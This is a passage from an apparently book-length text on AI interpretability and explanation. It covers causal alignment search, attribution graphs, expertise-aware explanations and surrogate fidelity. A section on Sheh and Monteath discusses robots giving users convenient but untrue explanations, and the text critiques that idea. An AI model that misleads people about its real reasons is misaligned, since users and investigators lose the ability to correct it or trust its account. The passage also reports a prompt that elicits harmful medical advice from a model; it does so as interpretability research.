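| Nothing | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| First neuron | 26 | −3 | 18.75 |
| Second neuron | 9 | −6 | 5.25 |
| Their average | 16 | 4 | 13 |

If we plot the two activations on a graph, *S* runs diagonally, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns one axis with *S*. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, a method that repeatedly adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the outputs that the small model predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the language model Llama, uses the same method and keeps the network unchanged during the search.

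The rotation can make a big difference. In a network trained to compare pairs of objects, researchers couldn't match the small model to any sets of whole neurons, but Geiger and colleagues report that applying a rotation was enough to find a match.

### When the mapping does the work

The mapping can also be more complicated than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the mapping, any small model that solves the task fits any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions. The main assumptions are that each input produces a distinct pattern of activations and that some pattern exists for every possible output. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the exact input from the pattern, work out what the small model would answer after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer,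 so in effect the mapping does the calculation instead of the network.

They also showed this in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The small model has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

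The theorem proves only that a mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that one could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This caveat is less reassuring than it sounds, because they measured the accuracy of the mapping for the random models on examples it wasn't trained on.

A better defence is to restrict the mapping. When only rotations were allowed, the fit was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model learned the task. Geiger and colleagues accept that the result depends on which mappings are allowed, and argue that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, in particular whether it helps with prediction and generalisation. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, on the assumption that networks store information linearly. A linear test would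 miss any concept stored non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored that way in a large pretrained language model, whereas Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly.

Linear mappings can go wrong too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" step when Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with the value from the second should give 81. A rotation couldn't find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could, and swapping the variable's value usually gave the predicted answer.

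The carry variable was an illusion created by the mapping, which had tied together two unrelated directions in the activations. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers deleted both directions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model didn't rely on them, but not proof, because a model can sometimes make up for a deleted part. The same technique could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is not a plausible method of addition.

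They also found a variable that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A model doesn't need this rule to process English, so high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a variable. It would make sense to repeat the search on an untrained network and with a deliberately absurd small model, and to distrust the original result if either also reaches high accuracy.

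### Attribution graphs

A swap test also must start with a good guess. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that doesn't need one. The method has four steps and produces an *attribution graph*, which traces how a language model got from one prompt to its next word.

**Replacing neurons with readable features.** The researchers train a substitute for the neurons, called a transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' combined output at every layer. Training penalises it for using many of its units at once, so each unit tends to respond to something specific, such as the word "Digital" or the state of Texas. They call these units *features* and label them by looking at the texts that activate them most. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million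 features, with an average of 235 active for each word or word fragment.

The transcoder isn't accurate enough to replace the neurons on its own. In a test on a smaller model, with easy prompts left out, the version with a transcoder chose the same next word as the original for only half of the prompts. The researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt, called an error node, that makes up the difference exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier words the model uses.

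**Tracing influences.** Each arrow in the graph has a weight equal to the activation of the feature it comes from times the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To rank the features, the researchers ignore the signs, convert the arrows into each feature to shares that sum to 1, and add up all the paths to the output. If *A* is the table of shares, the table of total influences is

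*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

where the powers count paths of two steps, three steps and so on. For example, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital" and 10% directly from "Dallas", and "Texas" gets 80% of its own input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" is then 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.58, although its direct arrow is only 0.10.

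**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. The researchers report the effect of different settings for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. *Completeness* here means the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining features account for:

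| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

**Grouping by hand.** Graphs for other prompts often still have hundreds of nodes after pruning, so the researchers combine related features into *supernodes*. In another acronym prompt, the model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The acronym depended only on the word starting with D, so the researchers merged the three features. For a question about computers, the same features might belong in separate groups.

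### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". After grouping, the graph has two main chains that meet at the end:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

So the model did work out the state on the way to the answer, although a shortcut that skips this step also contributed.

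The graph describes the version of the model with the transcoder, so the researchers checked it against the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much like an interchange test of a small model whose variable is "the state", but it is less strict because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some swaps to places that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

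Researchers who start without a guess can find variables they didn't expect. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 through parallel paths, rather than by the school method of carrying. Some paths estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the account is still incomplete.

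The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then, they say, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 80% figure is the share of influence within the graph that remains after pruning. Some of that influence comes from error nodes that nobody can interpret, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model people understand.

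### The substitute is not the original

The transcoder has to match the network's activations layer by layer, which is a stricter requirement than imitating only the system's outputs, as some surrogates do. But the transcoder could still reach those activations in a different way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the version with the transcoder, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

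A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify too much. On a prompt about capitals, a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps. This made the graph shorter, but if the original model does go through those steps, the graph leaves them out.

Fixing the attention patterns causes a more serious gap. When the researchers asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of features that respond to the letter B on the correct option. The model identified 1945 as correct through attention, which the graph didn't show, so the graph's explanation was true but told the reader almost nothing.

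The main reply is that researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model, as with Texas and California. The graphs also have some general support, since the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But the tests usually change whole groups of features at once, and they can't reveal a mechanism missing from the graph.

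### Who chooses the groups?

The final diagram also depends on the person who draws it. Ameisen and colleagues group features by the shared property that matters for the claim they want to make, and leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. They also don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagram explains, because it deliberately leaves out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The pruning figures come from an earlier stage.

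Lindsey and colleagues reply that they choose the labels and groups before they run the tests, so the tests can prove them wrong. If suppressing the "Texas" group had made no difference, for example, their explanation would have failed. This gives some protection against wishful grouping, but a successful test shows only that this group of features has the expected effect. Someone else could divide the same graph into different groups that might also pass.

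*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by fixed rules, based on how they respond to a range of related prompts, and then swaps one labelled group for another. As a useful control, it also changes other features with the same total influence, chosen without regard to their labels. If both changes had the same effect, the labels would explain nothing.

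### Grouping by machine

Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping in 2025, but found that no method covered all the groupings they needed. Two papers from 2026 report more success. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) work with the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. This avoids the transcoder's errors, though they still approximate how the neurons affect each other. They describe each neuron by the words in the prompt that activate it and the answers it promotes or suppresses, and group neurons that are similar in both respects. Language models then write the labels.

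On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off another group, labelled "capital city first token", made the model answer "Texas". No person had chosen the groups, and these results are what one would expect if the model finds the state first and then its capital.

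The researchers also studied a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to give dangerous medical advice. In it, a hurried user has five pills left and complains about "ridiculous" advice. The model gave harmful answers 28% of the time. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised this to 90%, and switching them off lowered it to 12%. The method had picked out one word in a long prompt as a key variable. The automatic labels may be misleading, though. Switching off a group labeled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful answers completely, but the researchers think that in this case the group handles following instructions in general.

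Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They give a language model a short description of each feature and ask it to form and name the groups, then assign the remaining features and tidy up. They used tools that Anthropic's researchers helped release in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), these tools work on popular models with public weights. Grouping the features of a heavily pruned graph cost about 5 cents, whereas a full analysis by hand can take one to two hours.

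In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the language model found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely. The groups were about as easy to interpret as human-made ones. When another language model was given a group's description and ten features, it picked out the feature that belonged to the group 67% of the time for human-made groups and 81% of the time for machine-made groups about the same size as the human-made ones. This test measures whether a group is coherent, not whether its features play the same role in the network. The grouping method ignores the arrows between features, so it could combine features that have similar meanings but different roles.

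Automated grouping takes little effort and is repeatable, but someone still sets the level of detail. Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, testing 16 and 64 for the questions about capitals. The program regroups the features from scratch for each number, so switching from 16 to 64 may rearrange features across groups instead of dividing each group into smaller ones. Patel and colleagues left the number to the language model. When they gave it the full graph instead of the top 50 features, the average number of grouped features rose from 27 to 208, but the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. The grouped graph stays small enough to read, but on arithmetic problems the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the calculation.

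Features also vary in how specific they are. Ameisen and colleagues tried 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Each feature was active only in certain contexts, and larger transcoders produced even more specific features. The researchers conclude that the method probably needs features at several levels of generality, so that a general "say during" feature could group the more specific versions.

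## Matching the level of detail to the user

An engineer and a visitor may need different explanations of the same robot action. Ideally, each explanation would include only what the user didn't already know, but the program that produces it rarely has a record of what its users know. Their questions can still provide some evidence. A user who suggests an alternative plan presumably believes it would work, so if it wouldn't, the suggestion points to a gap in that user's knowledge.

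### What a suggested plan reveals

Sreedharan and colleagues based a method on this idea, Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling (HELM), in the 2021 paper that contains the rover example. HELM assumes that the user understands the robot's task model except for some missing variables. For example, a user might not know about the battery requirement but be right about everything else. The designer lists the variables users might be missing, and the program has to allow for different combinations of them.

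Suppose the list has two variables, "the battery is above 75%" and "the solar panels are active", and both are false at the start. A novice suggests driving straight to the rock and sampling it. An engineer, who knows how much energy sampling takes, suggests driving there, charging from the solar panels and then sampling. We can check each plan against each version of the model that a user might have in mind:

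| Variables the user is missing | Novice's plan | Engineer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| Battery | Works | Fails |
| Solar panels | Fails | Works |
| Both | Works | Works |

The novice's plan rules out the two models that include the battery, because a user with either of those would have seen that the plan fails. The same answer refutes the plan in both remaining models: sampling requires a battery above 75%, the battery is lower than that, and the reset at the lander recharges it. The engineer's plan rules out the two models that include the solar panels, and the answer is that charging from the panels requires them to be active, but they are off. Neither answer would help the other user, because the engineer's plan already accounts for the battery and the novice's plan doesn't use the panels.

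These models form a *lattice*, a diagram with the full model at the bottom and lines leading up to models with one fewer variable each. Five candidate variables, as in the paper's version of the rover, give up to 32 models, and 12 variables give up to 4,096. The program only needs to test the models at the top, which have the fewest variables, because a plan that works in one model also works in every model with fewer variables.

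A suggested plan reveals gaps in a user's knowledge, but it can't confirm what they know. The engineer obviously knows about the battery, but HELM can't rule out the last row of the table, because the plan also works in a model with neither variable and the engineer might have added the charging step for no reason.

The program can find the shortest answer without knowing which variables the user already knows about. If one of those variables ruled out the user's suggested plan, the user would have noticed and suggested something different. The program can therefore prepare its answer for the least informed user who might have asked the question. Sreedharan and colleagues show that the shortest answer for that user is also the shortest for the real one. The argument assumes that people check their suggestions against everything they know. Someone who forgot about a variable, such as the battery,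 will get a reminder, which seems harmless.

### Why a refuted plan stays refuted

After hearing about the battery, the novice still doesn't know about the solar panels, the sample store and many other details, but none of these can make the plan work. The plan fails because sampling requires a charged battery, the battery starts low, and nothing in the plan charges it. Adding another variable can give an action more conditions, and so give the plan another reason to fail, but it can't remove the battery condition or change what happens to the battery.

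Since deleting a variable never makes a working plan fail, a plan that fails in the simplified model also fails in the full one. Users can therefore learn more about the rover later without finding that the first explanation was wrong.

The guarantee depends on actions having fixed effects. Suppose driving drains the battery only in a dust storm. If we delete the storm variable from the model, driving always drains the battery, and a plan that works in calm weather will seem to fail. Models with conditional effects need a more careful way of removing variables.

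### Answering several suggestions at once

Users often have more than one alternative in mind. The program then needs a set of variables that refutes all of them with the shortest explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues measure how much a variable adds to the explanation by counting the separate facts the user has to learn about it, such as "sampling soil also requires a battery above 75%".

Suppose an observer suggests four plans for the rover, with invented costs:

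| Suggested plan | Battery above 75% (cost 5) | Store empty (cost 4) | Lander visible (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample two rocks in a row | Refutes | Refutes | – |
| Sample a rock, then some soil | Refutes | Refutes | – |
| Sample a rock and send the data from there | Refutes | – | Refutes |
| Recharge, sample a rock and send the data from there | – | – | Refutes |

The *greedy rule* picks the variable with the lowest value of

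cost of the variable / number of remaining plans that it refutes

and repeats until no plans remain. The battery scores 5/3, or about 1.67, the store scores 4/2 = 2 and the lander scores 5/2 = 2.5. The rule picks the battery first. Only the last plan is left, which requires the lander variable, so the total cost is 10. The best answer would have been the store and the lander, which cost 9.

This is an example of *set cover*, a well-known problem in which one looks for the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item. Here each variable is a set, and the plans it refutes are its items. The match is exact because two variables together refute only the plans that at least one of them refutes alone. No known method finds the cheapest cover quickly in every case, but the greedy rule never does too badly. If no variable refutes more than *k* plans, its cost is at most

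1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*

times the lowest possible cost. This sum grows like ln *k*, the natural logarithm. The paper gives the limit as ln *k* itself, which is slightly too low. In the rover example *k* is 3 and ln 3 is about 1.10, which would allow a cost of at most 9.89, but the greedy rule's answer costs 10. The sum is 1.83, which allows up to 16.5.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the rule on five standard planning domains, with 30 problems in each. They randomly chose half of the variable types as the ones a user might be missing, and generated plans that worked in a simplified model but failed in the full one. In a satellite-scheduling domain with four plans to refute, a search that always finds the optimal answer took 18.67 seconds on average. The greedy rule took 5.85 seconds, just over 68% less, and its answers scored only about 1.4% worse (43.88 instead of 43.27, where lower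 is better).

The rule is sometimes slower than the full search because it has to work out in advance which plans each variable refutes. For a single plan in the rover domain, it took 19.18 seconds instead of 7.86. With four plans it was about four times as fast as the full search, but it still took 49 seconds, which is a long time to wait for an answer.

The benchmarks also show how much the length of an answer depends on the domain. For the rover, refuting four plans took about 11 facts, compared with 193 for describing every variable on the list. For the satellites, it took 43 out of 63, so the user had to learn about two thirds of the list anyway. In a puzzle about pushing boxes, a single variable came with 51 facts on average. An explanation with only one key variable can therefore still be too long, and a program might do better to mention only the facts that affect the suggested plan.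 (Sreedharan and colleagues also used a version of this puzzle to test whether simplified explanations make the work easier for people.)

### Plans that work but cost more

Sometimes the user's plan would reach the goal but would take longer or cost more than the robot's. HELM can handle this case too, because adding variables to a model can raise a plan's cost but never lower it. Once the user's plan turns out to cost more than the robot's, adding further detail won't change that.

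However, refuting a plan may now require a combination of variables. Suppose the rover's plan takes 50 minutes and the observer thinks another route would take 40. Rough ground on that route adds 6 minutes, and a slow data link adds another 6. Neither alone justifies the rover's choice, but together they bring the observer's plan to 52 minutes. The greedy rule looks for variables that refute a plan on their own, so it would find nothing here, and the program has to search combinations.

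In one test, the robot had to stack heavy and light blocks. Stacking a heavy block on a light one made it unsteady, and stacking anything on an unsteady block carried a large penalty. The search correctly identified "unsteady" as the only variable the user needed to know about. Across four such domains, with only five problems in each, the average number of variables ranged from 4 to 6.6.

### When the user is wrong as well as uninformed

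People also have false beliefs. A user may know that sampling depends on the battery but think that 50% is enough, or believe that the rover recharges as it drives. The user's model then isn't a simplified version of the robot's, and a suggested plan no longer reliably shows which variables the user is missing.

Sreedharan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the user could be wrong about anything. The program starts from a model with no variables, finds a set of variables that refutes the plan, and gives the user the complete facts about each one. For the battery, these are its starting level and every action that requires or changes it. If the user accepts the corrections, the plan fails for the same reason as before. False beliefs about the sample store or the solar panels can't make the plan work, because the failure depends only on the battery.

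This makes the explanation longer. Without information about which facts the user has wrong, the program has to give every fact about the battery, including many the user already knows. An older approach called model reconciliation starts with an explicit model of the user's beliefs and corrects only the differences that matter. Its explanations can be much shorter, but somebody has to know or learn the user's beliefs first.

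The method also can't correct a belief about something missing from the robot's model. If the observer thinks the rover turned back because it was afraid of the dark, and the model has no variable for light, the program can explain the battery's role in the decision but can't tell the observer that fear wasn't the reason.

### Fixed levels for different jobs

A simpler way to choose the level is to go by the person's job. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, propose one level for programmers, one for designers and one for end users. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and BDI agents are programs written in those terms. If the rover were such a program, the three answers to "Why did it go to the lander?" might look like this:

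| Level | For | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Programmers | The program selected its "recharge" routine while working on the goal "sample rock" |
| Design | Designers | It intended to recharge because it had adopted the goal of a full battery |
| Domain | End users | The mission requires a charged battery before sampling |

The explanations come from a log of what the program did, which at the lowest level includes each message received, each routine selected and each goal created or suspended. A set of rules turns these events into the beliefs, goals and intentions of the next level up. Each level has its own rule for finding causes. At the programmers' level, the explanation for an event is the nearest goal the program was working on. At the designers' level, it is the closest event that brought it about, so an intention explains an action and a goal explains the intention.

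Because the events at one level come from those below, a user can ask for an explanation at any level without switching to an unrelated account. But the prototype covers only the first two levels. The end-user level requires knowledge of the system's purpose, which the log doesn't contain. Yan and colleagues leave this level for future work and suggest building it from the written descriptions of user needs that software teams often produce at the start of a project.

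Job titles are a rough guide to what people know. A programmer may know every routine in the rover's software but nothing about geology. The geologist who uses the rover may know exactly why a fresh sample matters and have no interest in the routines. Basing the level of detail on a user's job is a reasonable starting point, particularly because it doesn't require asking the user any questions, but users need a way to switch levels.

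### The main point and the exact figure

These approaches change which facts a person hears, but an explanation can also present those facts more or less precisely. Broniatowski (2021) applies a psychological theory called fuzzy-trace theory to this choice in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the theory, people store information in several forms at once, from the exact words and numbers to a *gist*, the simple meaning they take from them. They prefer to make decisions using the least precise form that still lets them tell the options apart.

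For the rover's battery, the forms might be:

- There isn't enough charge to sample.
- The battery is lower than it needs to be.
- The battery is at 62%, and sampling requires more than 75%.

The first is enough for a user who only wonders why the rover turned back, but a user who wants to know whether a short stop in the sun would solve the problem needs the third.

Broniatowski separates the meaning of a result from the mechanism that produced it. When a car's warning light comes on, the mechanism is that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel. To the driver, the light means that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Similarly, an explanation for a rejected rental applicant could list the weights in the scoring formula and the threshold they missed, or it could state that they have no rental history. The explanation about rental history is shorter and more useful to the applicant,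 because it shows them what to change. A developer who suspects an error in the formula would need the weights and threshold.

Broniatowski reviews evidence that experts rely on gist more than novices do when they make decisions in their own field, because they have learned which distinctions matter. Experts may still ask more detailed questions, as HELM's engineer did. In one of the report's examples, a novice compares several programs for detecting malicious accounts and picks the one whose accusations are never wrong in testing. An expert who sees the same perfect score thinks it is too good to be true.

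People in the same job also differ in how comfortable they are with numbers and how much they enjoy careful thinking, so no single level of detail suits them all. A good explanation for an expert may therefore be a short main point in the field's terms, with the figures available underneath.

Rounding a figure to its gist involves a judgement, however. Another example in the report is a program that advises against antibiotics because the chance of a bacterial infection is between 5% and 10%. The suggested gist is that antibiotics have "virtually nil" chance of helping. Broniatowski acknowledges that an experienced doctor with a frail patient might instead describe the same figure as a small but real risk, and prescribe the drug to be safe. The choice of wording therefore largely determines the decision. It would be safer to give the number along with the gist whenever the stakes are high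 enough for people to disagree about the gist.

### Letting the user ask for more

A program can avoid much of the guesswork about how much detail a user wants by starting with a short answer and letting the user ask for more. MYCIN's WHY command worked this way, as does letting the user ask what happens between two landmarks.

This works only if the explanations at different levels of detail are consistent. HELM's are, because adding variables never makes a refuted plan work again. In Erwig and Kumar's value trees, a detailed explanation can seem to contradict the coarse one, as in the Honda example, and a user who clicks for more detail may think the program has changed its answer.

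Revealing the easier details first also helps. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts away groceries. Some of its rules are easy to understand, such as that medicine goes in the medicine cabinet. Others concern how its arm can move, and most people lack the background to follow them. Even a single idea can have several levels of detail: whether the robot can pick up an object, which part of the object it can hold, and the exact point where it must grip. HELM lets the designer put the easier variables first. It adds a penalty to the cost of each harder variable, based on the cost of the variables that should come before it. The explanation then includes arm movements only if the simpler rules aren't enough to answer the question.

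Users may also ask about the robot's plan instead of their own, such as how the rover can sample a rock when its battery was low. In HELM, the answer adds the battery variable to the user's model, which shows that the reset recharged the battery.

The weakness of this approach is that people must know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of the solar panels won't ask whether they are on. A novice who is satisfied with the first answer may also stop before reaching a detail that would have changed their decision.

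### Language models that hold the conversation

Language models make follow-up questions much easier to ask, because users can type them in their own words. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this with 131 people, none of them planning experts, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The afternoon was far too short for all 19 possible goals, each of which was worth some points. Ordinary planning software found 224 minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all fit but would if any one were dropped.

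One group of 65 people chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers in a standard format that listed every relevant conflict. The other 66 could type any question or click on one that a language model suggested. A language model translated the question for the planning software, then put the result into ordinary language. For example, if the plan includes taking the children to a match and the user asks how to find time to cook, the answer is that they would have to cancel the match.

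| | Fixed questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average points (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in points wasn't significant, so the conversation didn't noticeably improve people's plans. It did halve the number of questions, mostly because people could ask things like "Can I add any other goals?" With the fixed list, they would have had to ask about each goal separately. The language model group also rated the explanations significantly more helpful.

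Within that group, participants who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the fixed-question group. This might mean that people benefit more from conversation when they use it more, or that keener participants both asked more questions and planned better.

Most of the conversations were short, and half consisted of one question and one answer. Users asked 61.7% of their questions by clicking on a suggestion, so the suggestions strongly influenced what they found out. If a program never suggests a question about cost, many users will probably never ask one.

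In a sample of 100 questions, the language model interpreted 91 correctly. When it passed a question to the planning software, the interface first told the user how the model had understood it, so the user could catch mistakes. But the researchers didn't measure whether the answers were still correct after the language model selected and summarised the conflicts, which is the step that sets the level of detail. If the model leaves out the wrong conflict, an impossible plan could look possible. The study used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so current models may do better at both steps.

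When no planning software can supply the answer, a language model can run experiments before explaining a decision. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that does this for self-driving cars. The language model can remove a vehicle from a simulation, add one, make a vehicle do something different or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment. After up to ten rounds, it writes its explanation.

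In one scenario, a car moves into the left lane after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 missed the real cause and explained that the other vehicle had moved ahead and left space for the car to change lanes. In an example run with the simulator, the model removed the other vehicle and found that the car stayed in its lane. It then put the vehicle back and made the car stay in its lane, and found that this was slower and less safe. A third vehicle had no influence, so the explanation could leave it out.

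Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 against an expert's account. Correctness scores rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. Claude 3.5 also predicted where the car was going more accurately when given explanations from four of the five models. Its predictions of the car's next action improved with explanations from two models and got worse with those from the other three.

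These results probably overstate how well AXIS works. The researchers used its explanation from whichever round the judge had rated best, whereas the models without the simulator had only one attempt. A real user would get the last explanation, which may not be the best. AXIS also did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally, because the language models never tested that possibility. It had trouble with hidden vehicles too, such as one behind a building. The researchers had told the models that some vehicles might be hidden, but the models either missed their influence or assumed that every vehicle except the one in question was hidden.

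AXIS doesn't adapt its explanations to the reader. For each model, the researchers chose "concise" or "complex" wording based on which got better correctness scores from the language model used as a judge. They chose concise explanations for the smallest model and complex ones for the rest. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that many people would consider unnecessary. A language model therefore seems a poor substitute for readers in deciding how much detail they want.

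### Telling people what they will accept

A program that adapts its explanations to its users could end up telling them whatever satisfies them. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, accept this in some cases. They argue that a service robot's explanation of a surprising action doesn't have to come from its actual decision process. It may be better, in their view, to choose one that the user is "more likely to understand or accept over what is true". Their condition is that the explanation must be plausible enough wherever people are likely to see the robot act. (The paper first appeared in 2018, and its authors posted a copy online in 2026.)

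This view is defensible because such an explanation is meant to make people comfortable with the robot and help them use it, and a full account of its calculations would do neither. People often can't give the true causes of their own actions either, because much of their decision-making isn't conscious. Sheh and Monteath also set a much stricter standard for accident investigations and legal compliance, where they say people need the true reason.

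But a false explanation can cause trouble even when little is at stake. In one of their examples, a robot takes the long way around a building because someone called Fred told it to the week before. Suppose it says instead that the long way is quieter, which is pleasant to hear and fits everything the user has seen so far. A user who wants it to hurry might clear the corridor, and the robot would still take the long way. With the true explanation, the user could have cancelled Fred's instruction.

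It is also hard to know in advance which everyday explanations will later matter in an investigation. The same robot may knock someone over on its detour, and its earlier explanations then become evidence. Sheh and Monteath point out that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation reflects the real decision process. If robots sometimes give convenient explanations, people have reason to doubt the true ones too.

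The better way to handle complexity is to simplify without inventing anything. The soundness condition requires that any limit in the simplified model also exists in the full one, and HELM meets the same standard when it refutes a plan. Explanations can still vary widely to suit the user. In another of Sreedharan and colleagues' examples, a rover returns to base before observing a sandstorm. It could tell a mission controller that it has to drop off its samples first, and tell an engineer that its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. Both reasons are true, and either is enough to explain the detour.

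A program can give a sound explanation and still mislead the user by its choice of true reasons. A delivery robot might be unable to bring a parcel today because its battery is too low and because its owner serves premium customers first. Either reason would rule out the delivery. If the robot mentions only the battery, which is easier to accept, the customer may wait for it to recharge and still not get the parcel. HELM's costs and penalties are supposed to represent how hard a variable is to explain, but a company could just as easily set a high cost for anything embarrassing. The program would then mention the embarrassing reason only when no other reason was enough.

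Part of the remedy is to base the costs only on how hard something is to understand, and to let outsiders inspect those costs. Users should also be able to ask "Is that the only reason?" HELM could answer this with almost no extra computation, because the greedy rule has already calculated which variables refute each plan. For the delivery robot, it would list the battery and the premium customers, so the customer would know not to wait.

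## Checking the explanation against the system

An explanation can suit its reader and still be wrong about the system, so whoever produces it has to compare it with what the system does. The comparison is most direct for a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complex one, such as a decision tree fitted to a neural network's choices. One can run both models on the same states and count how often they agree.

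### How a score of 95% can mislead

*Fidelity* means how closely the simplified account matches what the system does. The simplest measure is

fidelity = states in which both choose the same action / states tested

If the actions are continuous, such as how hard to brake, one can measure the average distance between the two actions instead.

Suppose we test a surrogate for a self-driving car in 1,000 states. It chooses the same action as the car in 950 of them, and the 50 misses are all the emergency stops:

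| Situation | States | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Emergency stops | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The surrogate describes a car that never makes an emergency stop. Adding another 9,000 states of ordinary driving would raise fidelity to 99.5%, but the surrogate would still miss every emergency.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

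The obvious remedy is to give each state a weight for how much a wrong action would cost there:

weighted fidelity = total weight of the states in which both agree / total weight of all states

If a wrong action counts for 1 point in ordinary driving and 100 in an emergency, the surrogate's weighted fidelity is 950 / (950 + 5,000), or about 16%.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used such weights to build the surrogate in the first place. Their method, VIPER, turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree. The weight of a state *s* is

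*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the value of following the network's policy from *s*, and the second term is the value of the worst action there. The HIGHLIGHTS program used nearly the same gap to choose its clips. VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Draw a training sample from the record, picking states in proportion to their weight, and fit a tree to it.
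3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. Add these to the record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that performs best in tests.

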